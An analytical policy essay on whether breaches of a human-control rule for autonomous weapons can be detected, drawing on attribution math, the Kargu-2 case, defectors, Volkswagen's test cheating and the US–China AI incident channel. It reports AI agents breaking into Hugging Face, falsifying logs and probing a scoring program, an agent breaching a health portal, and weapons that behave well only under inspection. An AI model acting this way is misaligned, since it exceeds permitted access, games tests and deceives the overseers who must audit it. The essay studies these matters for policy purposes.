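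A government that says its drone malfunctioned admits that the drone was its own but denies that anyone ordered the attack or wanted the result. This claim is convenient because wreckage often shows who built a drone and sometimes who flew it, but the owner holds the evidence about orders and intentions. Without a leak from inside the attacker's forces, the victim may never be able to disprove the claim. A government can also deny that the attack was its own act by saying that hackers had taken over the drone.

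Such claims are plausible because machines do fail. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes one of the Patriot accidents of 2003. Two days into the invasion of Iraq, American troops followed the air-defence computer's recommendation and shot down a British Tornado jet that they had mistaken for an incoming missile.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 attacks like the one on the patrol boat are deliberate and 80 are malfunctions. Investigators find a clue, for example that the attack came an hour before a ground offensive. They would see this clue in 90 per cent of deliberate attacks and 30 per cent of malfunctions, which makes 18 deliberate attacks and 24 malfunctions. The chance that this attack was deliberate is therefore 18 out of 42, or about 43 per cent. That is more than double the initial 20 per cent, but a malfunction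 is still more likely. A second, equally strong and independent clue would raise the chance to 69 per cent.

Now the owner announces that the drone malfunctioned. If all governments say this, whether innocent or guilty, the victim hears it in all 42 cases and the estimate stays at 43 per cent. The denial would be informative only if some guilty governments didn't make it. If one in ten guilty governments admitted the attack, perhaps to frighten their rival, a denial would lower the estimate to 40 per cent.

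A guilty government can also make the clues less informative. If its planners know that investigators look for a ground offensive, they can let some drone attacks go ahead without one. If that reduced the share of deliberate attacks accompanied by an offensive from 90 to 50 per cent, finding one would raise the victim's estimate of the probability that the attack was deliberate only to 29 per cent.

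The excuse of a malfunction is most believable when a government's weapons are unreliable. If its drones malfunctioned a quarter as often, there would be 20 malfunctions for every 20 deliberate attacks, and the first clue alone would raise the estimated probability of a deliberate attack to 75 per cent. An air force that advertises how well it has tested its drones therefore makes its denials harder to believe.

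### Punishing on doubt

A victim that is unsure whether an attack was deliberate has to weigh two mistakes. Suppose it loses 3 points if it punishes an innocent rival and 2 if it lets a deliberate attack pass. It should then punish only if it thinks the attack was more than 60 per cent likely to be deliberate. One clue does not make it that confident, so it punishes only when it has two.

The table shows how this affects deterrence, using invented rates and the condition for permanent punishment after a public alarm. A side that breaks the human-control rule causes an incident in 30 per cent of months. When both sides comply, malfunctions cause an incident in 10 per cent of months. The weight on next month's payoff, *δ*, is 0.95, and mutual restraint is worth 2 a month.

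| When the victim punishes | Detection rate *d* | False-alarm rate *f* | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every incident | 30% | 10% | 2.6 |
| After an incident with one clue | 27% | 3% | 5.8 |
| After an incident with two clues | 24.3% | 0.9% | 7.6 |
| After every incident, if machines never malfunctioned | 30% | 0% | 11.4 |

Malfunctions weaken deterrence whatever the victim does. If it punishes every incident, *f* rises and the agreement is likely to collapse over an accident. If it waits for clues, *d* falls, although in this example the better evidence more than makes up for that. Waiting helps only if the clues exist and investigators can find them. If they found the second clue only half the time when it was there, the threat would deter gains of up to 4.1 instead of 7.6. If the victim insisted on proof it could never get, the threat would deter nothing. Doubt can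 also reduce the punishment. If the victim's allies support only half of the usual penalty, each figure in the last column halves.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attack with an unclear author took place in Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli began an offensive against General Khalifa Haftar's troops. A UN panel of experts described the fighting in a report dated 8 March 2021. Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the passages that later became famous.

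The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using image recognition. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

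This describes what the weapon could do. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked without a link to its operator, and its use of "or" leaves unclear whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone carried out a given attack. It also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The next paragraph of the report mentions "significant casualties", which James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová reprints, took to mean casualties among Haftar's forces in general. But the panel seems to be referring to those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

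Two specialists Vincent interviewed read the report differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning played a part in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously, but that people didn't necessarily know whether it had. He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to tell which weapon caused which casualties.

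News outlets covered the report in late May 2021, and several claimed more than the panel had. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* kept the word "may" but added deaths and the idea that no human had been consulted. Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021) reported that the panel had found that Turkey itself probably used the weapon against people, but in the passages of the report that Rešlová reprints, the Tripoli government's forces carry out the offensive and Turkey brings in the technology. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was more careful, noting that the report did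 not specify whether anyone had been hurt.

The physical evidence doesn't show whether a human chose the target. Live Science mentions the remains of one Kargu-2, which prove that the weapon was in Libya. But as Kallenborn told Vincent, a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode, so the wreck is equally likely in both cases. The owner had no need to claim a malfunction, since it presumably wanted to hit a retreating enemy. The only doubt was about who made the decision, which is what a human-control rule depends on.

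### When the owner finds out late

An owner acting in good faith may not know what its AI system has done. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

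OpenAI took longer in another case. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened and at least ten days after finding out.

In both cases the company was investigating its own systems, with far better access than a rival government would have. An army would usually notice sooner if one of its missiles had hit a ship, so these delays are better evidence about cyberattacks than about drones. But the falsified logs matter for drones too. Altmann and Gubrud's tamper-proof records would have to be secure against the weapon's own software as well as a dishonest owner.

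Evidence about the attack's purpose took even longer to emerge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported on 26 August that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the exercise's scoring program worked. A victim trying to decide within days whether a hostile government was behind the attack would not have had this finding.

A week's delay in identifying an attacker matters in a crisis because the right response depends on who it was. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND began in spring 2025, in which about 50 participants in all played senior American officials after a simulated cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan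 Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a coalition that included China. If AI agents had escaped human control, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks, which the United States could hardly request while mobilising against China.

Participants in the exercise looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. These measures limit the damage but do not punish anyone. The participants learned after a week of game time that rogue agents were to blame, but real officials may have to decide without ever learning who was responsible.

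### Who forgives a machine

A claim of malfunction is more useful if the audience is lenient toward machines, but American specialists do not seem to be. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran survey experiments with US national security experts, some of whom considered an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. These experts thought retaliation was more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only humans operated it. One possible reason is that a faulty program may be running on many other drones and could cause more accidents than one careless operator.

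These experts had been told that the event was an accident. A real victim must first decide whether to believe that, and the study does not show whether people find an accident more believable when a machine caused it than when a human did. A government might still prefer to blame a software failure, even if it got less sympathy that way, because its rival would find that excuse harder to disprove.

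The public at home may be kinder to the soldiers involved. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, who blamed a drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the drone was more autonomous. Some of the blame may go to the machine, since research reviewed in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blame machines they regard as highly autonomous more than supervised ones. Neither result shows that the public would forgive the government that bought the drone.

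The country that owns the weapon also has to decide what to do after an accident. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 security experts in 48 teams play American officials in a crisis near Taiwan. An autonomous American weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The teams then planned their next move, and their choices differed depending on whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo. No version of the game had a human cause the casualties, so the results do not show whether a machine's mistake is easier to contain than a person's. They do suggest that the victim's first reaction can shape what follows, even when the side that fired knows it was an accident.

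### What the excuse costs

A government that blames its own machine admits that it lost control of a weapon, and governments are reluctant to admit this. Enemies learn that the weapon is unreliable, allies may refuse to fight alongside it, and the government's own soldiers may stop trusting it. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploited an AI model that a fictional state had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the developer "meant admitting a governance failure". The model was not a weapon, but a defence ministry that had praised its drones would face a similar embarrassment.

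The admission is worse under a human-control rule. If a government has promised that a person approves every attack, it cannot say "the drone chose the target by itself" without admitting a breach. It can still say that the operator misidentified the target, that the guidance failed after approval, or that a crew switched on the autonomous mode without orders. The first two excuses admit no breach, and the third puts the blame on a subordinate. A guilty government would therefore often do better to blame a person, and the American experts' greater leniency toward human error would be another reason to do so.

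Guilty and innocent governments both suffer embarrassment, so embarrassment alone does not distinguish them. A government planning a valuable surprise attack would accept a week of bad headlines to avoid retaliation. To signal its innocence, a government needs to take a step that a guilty one would be less willing to take, such as grounding every drone of the same type until investigators have found the fault. A guilty government would lose the use of those drones just when it wanted to follow up its attack. Suppose that 80 per cent of innocent governments would ground their drones and only 20 per cent of guilty ones would. If the drones are grounded, the victim that had put the chance of a deliberate attack at 43 per cent should lower it to 16 per cent. But an innocent government at war may be unable to do without its drones.

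The law could also make the excuse less useful. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, warns in Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* that people may blame systems for malfunctioning rather than take responsibility for their decisions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that the international law on resorting to force already requires states to act in good faith and objectively reasonably, and she proposes measures to help them meet this standard when they use AI. Under this approach, a real malfunction does not excuse a state that never tested the system properly. The victim can ask for test records and maintenance logs, which are easier to examine than intentions. However, a strict standard also increases the legal consequences of genuine accidents, which gives a government that was careless but did not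 intend the incident another reason to hide what happened.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have tried to set up a way to report accidents to each other. An attempt in 2024 failed when an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of runaway AI and the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials revived the idea in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

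In September the US and Chinese governments used almost the same words to announce an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. In November Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two countries were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

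War on the Rocks points out that the US–Chinese arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. A government can falsely claim a malfunction as easily over a special line as at a press conference. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow had the same weakness, yet the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Neither superpower wanted to be drawn into a war with the other, so each had some reason to tell the truth. A channel is less useful to the victim of a planned attack than to governments that both want to avoid war.

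A message on the channel could be more credible if it were sent quickly. A government that reports a runaway drone before it reaches its target gives the victim a chance to shoot it down, which a deliberate attacker would seldom want. If 60 per cent of innocent governments gave such a warning and only 5 per cent of guilty ones did, a warning would lower the victim's estimate of the probability of guilt from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Silence would be weak evidence of guilt if innocent governments usually learned of accidents too late to give a warning. If they warned only 10 per cent of the time and guilty governments never did, silence would raise the estimate from 20 per cent to only about 22 per cent.

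Both governments would have to find and report incidents faster. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The higher threshold would produce fewer calls, and each would get more attention, but the two sides would have less practice and fewer chances to learn whether the other's explanations usually turn out to be true.

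China's chain of command may slow the channel further. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States before the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. An unanswered call during an AI incident would therefore be weak evidence of guilt. Tianjiao Jiang's proposal for a military hotline partly allows for this, because it includes a message that an incident is still under investigation. A government could send that message at once without committing to an explanation, although a guilty government could use it to gain time.

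An owner's claim that its drone malfunctioned would be more credible if it came with evidence than if it just came quickly. The owner could hand over the drone's attack record, let the victim's technicians examine a grounded drone of the same type, or show that it had reported the same fault before. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters at sea. It would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. Technicians who already know how a rival's drones normally behave can better judge whether a fault is real, but they might also learn how to defeat the drones. Triolo expects the incident channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

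Public accounts do not make clear whether the channel covers military weapons. EconoTimes says it covers serious incidents with each country's models, and the examples specialists gave VOA mostly concern cyberattacks. A drone attack on the wrong ship might therefore be handled through the existing military hotline, where calls went unanswered in 2023.

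## How hidden violations came to light: insiders, suppliers and outside tests

A rival that cannot get a drone's attack records may still hear from someone who programmed or flew it. Insiders revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme and Israel's nuclear arsenal, both of which foreign governments had suspected for years. Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring what its cars emitted on the road.

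### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention dates from April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet Union signed at once. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a weapons research organisation that posed as a civilian one, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and plants worked on the weapons under civilian cover, alongside five military facilities. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians, while estimates for the whole programme run up to 65,000 people. Many of them may not have known the purpose of their work.

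Outsiders had one strong clue in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

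Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989, more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated. He seems to have acted out of conscience. An unsigned online biography, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, says he told his British handlers that thinking about the work kept him awake. It also says he began planning his defection in 1988 but had to wait for his first permitted trip abroad. A state that controls its scientists' travel can therefore delay a leak even after someone has decided to talk.

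Soviet leaders rebuffed Western protests even after Pasechnik defected (*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, History News Network, 2010). Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat later known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and supplied more details. The United States and Britain were still challenging Russia over the programme in 1993, and Western experts could not visit its military sites, according to *Nuclear blindness*. Yeltsin had ordered the work to stop, but a 1993 article in The Spectator reported signs that people were disobeying him. The article was also the first in the British press to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected. Washington and London had kept their protests mostly private while they negotiated with Moscow over missiles and Germany, so the loss *L* that followed detection was small.

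### Vanunu and the Israeli arsenal

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona until 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there, including some of an underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. The Sunday Times published his account on 5 October 1986, about 20 years after the plant began work. It reported that only about 150 of the site's 2,700 or so workers could enter the secret building. Experts who studied his evidence estimated that Israel had made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought.

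Israel had not joined the treaty that forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, but it had assured the United States that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. American inspectors visited several times in the 1960s and found no weapons work. Before the visits, the Israelis had reportedly bricked up the lifts to the underground floors. A technician with only a camera could document what these government-backed inspectors had missed because he knew where the lifts were.

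Vanunu said he acted because he opposed nuclear weapons and thought Israelis had a right to know about them. Israel suffered no serious penalty. American intelligence had concluded by 1974 that Israel had the bomb, and the US government preferred not to raise the matter. Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Anyone at Dimona thinking of confirming his story could see that they risked similar punishment.

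### The car that recognised its test

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that checked the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time for signs of an official test. If these matched the laboratory routine, the car cleaned its exhaust properly. On the road, it released far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The software let the company appear to meet strict American limits without a costlier or less convenient exhaust system. German prosecutors later investigated several dozen people, but how many knew about the software at the time is still disputed.

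The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving, using portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The engineers published the results in May 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering regulators technical excuses. In August 2015 an employee defied management's instructions and told Californian officials about the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. The company admitted the deception in September, seven years after it first sold the cars. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the deception has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

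The insider spoke after the measurements had made the official story hard to maintain. Outside tests can also lead insiders to disclose violations of a human-control rule, since an officer who hears that the enemy already has good evidence may see less point in lying.

Governments could copy Volkswagen's test-detecting software more easily than their rivals could copy the road test that exposed it. A drone could ask for human approval whenever its computer recognised an inspection range, and attack without approval over enemy territory. Researchers caught Volkswagen because anyone can buy a car, drive it and measure the exhaust. A rival has to capture a working drone, which may erase its software first. If the software survives, engineers can put the drone on a test bench, cut its radio link, show pictures of targets to its camera and see whether it tries to release its weapon. If it does,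 that would show the drone has an autonomous mode, but the owner could still say that crews never used it.

### How often insiders talk

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes presents a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He assumes that each insider has the same small chance *u* of giving the secret away in a year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak exposes it. With *n* insiders, the expected rate of exposure is *φ* = 1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ a year, and the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*φt*).

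To estimate *u*, Grimes took three American secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each came out. He deliberately chose high figures for the number of insiders, which makes people look better at keeping secrets than they probably are. For the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, for example, he counted the agency's entire staff. The table adds the Soviet and Israeli programmes, calculated the same way.

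| Secret | People counted as insiders | Years hidden | Leaks per million insiders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 65,000 | 17.5 | 0.6 |
| Dimona, all staff | 2,700 | 20 | 13 |
| Dimona, staff of the secret building | 150 | 20 | 235 |

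At Grimes's lowest rate of about four leaks per million insiders a year, 1,000 insiders have a 4 per cent chance of exposure over ten years, and 50 insiders have a 0.2 per cent chance. At his highest rate, the chances are 89 and 11 per cent. The model is therefore little help in judging whether a particular secret will be exposed unless one knows what kind of people are keeping it.

Grimes wanted to show that scientists could not have faked the moon landings or invented climate change. The details hardly affect that conclusion for groups of several hundred thousand people, but they matter for a small military secret. All three of his cases are secrets that came out, which makes secrecy look harder than it is. He acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his high staff counts more than make up for it. It is hard to know whether he is right, because nobody can count the secrets that have lasted.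 If only one in ten comparable secrets had come out in the same time, his method would give a rate about a seventh as high.

The Soviet case suggests the bias could matter. At Grimes's lowest rate, a secret shared by 65,000 people would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 17 and a half years. Either most of those people didn't know the secret, or a closed state with strict travel rules can keep people silent much better than the American agencies did.

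Another weakness is the assumption that leaks are independent and equally likely each year, which Grimes states more formally in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. One person's experience can affect whether others leak: Vanunu's sentence may have silenced his colleagues, while an officer who talks safely to a reporter can encourage others. The model also counts only leaks that succeed. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about faulty forensic work, and they ignored him for years. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes the general formula, but the change does not affect a group of constant size.

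### Set against the rate that deters

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a monthly weight *δ* of 0.95 and a gain *g* of 1, deterrence required a detection rate of about 2.6 per cent a month, even without false alarms. A thousand insiders leaking at Grimes's lowest rate would produce a detection rate of only about 0.03 per cent a month. Reaching 2.6 per cent would take more than 90,000 insiders at that rate, or about 1,600 at his highest rate.

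Leaks can reveal old breaches as well as new ones, so even at a low monthly leak rate, the chance of exposure grows over a rivalry that lasts for decades. But in a 20-month war, a thousand insiders at the lowest rate would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of exposing a breach before the fighting stopped.

The risk of exposure therefore depends heavily on how many people have to know that a weapon skips its approval step. Suppose a state saves the autonomous mode for one operation and involves 50 people (an invented number): five programmers write it, 15 testers try it out, ten commanders plan its use and 20 operators launch the drones. The chance that any of them exposes the secret in a year is between 0.02 and 1.2 per cent. Some of them may know only part of it. The programmers can believe they are writing an emergency backup, and the testers can believe the software is for shooting down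 missiles, which the rule may allow. One officer may be enough to switch the mode on, by sending an update to every drone in the fleet.

Routine use is harder to hide. If 2,000 people see drones attack without approval, the chance of exposure in a year is 0.8 per cent at the lowest rate and 32 per cent at the highest. The higher figure works out to about 3.2 per cent a month, which would be just enough to deter a gain of 1.

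Operators would see the most, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Many would welcome a mode that gets more drones through the jamming and keeps their friends alive. Some would not know that their government had promised anything to the enemy. Others could not be sure whether someone had approved an attack before the link failed. An operator who did want to talk would risk being charged with helping the enemy.

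Wartime insiders sometimes talk. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the targeting software Lavender to a reporter within six months of the start of the war in Gaza. Even if 10,000 people had known how the army used it, six sources in half a year would be a rate of 1,200 per million a year, about 300 times Grimes's lowest rate. But the officers spoke anonymously in a country with an independent press, about a practice that troubled them and that many colleagues had taken part in. A technical secret known to 50 carefully chosen people in an authoritarian state would be much less likely to leak.

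### Suppliers as witnesses

A company that sells software to a government may notice how the government uses it. The company has its own staff, lawyers and reputation, and it may have written a human-control rule into the contract. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how useful a supplier can be as a witness.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop those as well, and when it refused, he declared it a risk to the military supply chain. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events and Anthropic's limited access to the models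 it had supplied. The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A limited safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and Anthropic would probably have needed someone else to tell it if the Pentagon had broken it.

An Anthropic executive once asked another Pentagon supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. The Pentagon cited this in its memorandum as a reason to distrust the company, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told officials that he did not object to that use. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Justice Department had argued that the government acted because the company refused to accept contract terms,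 not because of its opinions, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

In September, an appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a separate case under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of three judges considered it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court also relied on evidence that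 Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. While the September ruling stands, a supplier that objects to a military use risks having the objection count against it. That risk, and the billions of dollars Anthropic says the designation has cost it, give other companies good reason not to ask about military uses.

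OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement that would let a supplier see more of how its product is used. The Pentagon uses OpenAI's models only over the cloud, where the company runs its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearance work alongside the users. OpenAI says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits, and that it could end the contract if the government crossed them.

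Such access could expose some breaches, but the contract forbids less than the company's summary suggests. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, OpenAI's staff could see a fully autonomous attack that did not breach the contract. OpenAI also says its models will not run on devices in the field, where a drone's own computer would make the decision. Staff with clearance must also keep classified information secret.

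Suppliers can also know about a violation and stay quiet. Bosch made the engine-control software that Volkswagen adapted, and according to German press reports it warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using the test function on the road would be illegal. Volkswagen began selling cars with the adapted software the next year.

### What whistleblower laws cover

American law protects several groups who might learn that a weapon skips its approval step. Commanders may not punish service members for reporting wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Similar rules cover civilian officials and the employees of defence contractors. Separate and generally narrower rules cover intelligence agencies.

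For classified work, these laws protect reports made through approved channels, all of which lead to other parts of the same government. A person who gives secrets to a newspaper can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. No law protects a person who tells a foreign rival. An inspector general might stop the violation, but the rival would not learn that it had happened or that it had ended.

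To be protected, the report must also concern certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a breach of law or a serious danger to the public. An unwritten understanding between two presidents is not a law. An American officer who reported that a drone unit was ignoring what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen might therefore have no protection, unless the Pentagon had turned the understanding into an order. Writing the rule into domestic regulations would take little effort and would give such officers a violation to report.

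Newer AI laws leave gaps in protection for insiders who report on government or military AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the EU's whistleblower directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. In China, passing state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty.

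### Interviews and protected reporting

A treaty could give insiders a way to report violations to the other side. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective in verifying AI agreements, because they have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many accomplices a violator needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. They recommend keeping reports private and limited to a narrow range of subjects, so that a state can join without exposing its other secrets.

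Their more cautious judgement fits weapon software better, because both proposals concern the development of advanced AI, which takes a large workforce. Suppose inspectors interview 20 randomly chosen members of a 1,000-person drone force, and anyone who knows of a violation has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. If everyone knows, the interviews have a 64 per cent chance of exposing the violation. If only 50 people know, the chance is 5 per cent. Random selection also makes a person who talks harder to identify, because 19 others were interviewed the same week.

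Witnesses would need protection from their own government. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorised inspectors to question Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Few scientists agreed even to a private interview. Some were probably afraid, but others may have had nothing to reveal, because Iraq had already ended its weapons programmes. An inspector who hears many witnesses deny a violation likewise cannot tell whether they are afraid or telling the truth.

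### False and planted accusations

Some accusers lie. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany, claimed that he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. American officials gave him the code name Curveball and used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq without checking it properly. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, whom the invasion removed from power.

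Even rare false accusations can do harm, because true leaks are so rare. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a thousand insiders would expose a real violation about once in 250 years. If an honest government attracted one convincing false accusation in the same period, a rival could learn nothing from an accusation without other evidence. Offering payment or asylum encourages people to report real violations, but also to invent them.

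An accusation is much more useful when the accuser brings something that can be tested. The Sunday Times had embarrassed itself in 1983 with forged Hitler diaries, so it had a nuclear physicist question Vanunu for two days before it published. A week before the article appeared, the Sunday Mirror printed his photograph and suggested that his story was a hoax. Pasechnik's account gained support when Alibek, who had held a more senior post, arrived three years later with further details. A leaked program that would let a drone fire without approval is fairly weak evidence by itself, since anybody can write one. It is much stronger evidence if it runs on a captured drone and matches the way those drones have attacked.

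A guilty government can also use false accusations in its own defence. It might send a rival a forged log showing illegal attacks, wait for the rival to publish it, and then prove it was forged. An operator who later came forward with a real log would struggle to convince anyone.

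## Surveys: is there a taboo on machines that decide to kill?

Pasechnik and Vanunu seem to have talked because their work troubled them. The same feeling could prevent a breach if it led a programmer to refuse to write the autonomous mode or an operator to refuse to switch it on. A *taboo* is a prohibition that people follow without calculating what they would gain by breaking it. Most people never consider eating a dead neighbour, whether or not anyone is watching. By contrast, a government that follows a rule only to protect its reputation has no reason to follow it where nobody can see.

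Voters who hate killer robots cannot punish a breach they never hear about. Only the scruples of the people who order, build or operate a weapon can therefore restrain conduct that stays hidden.

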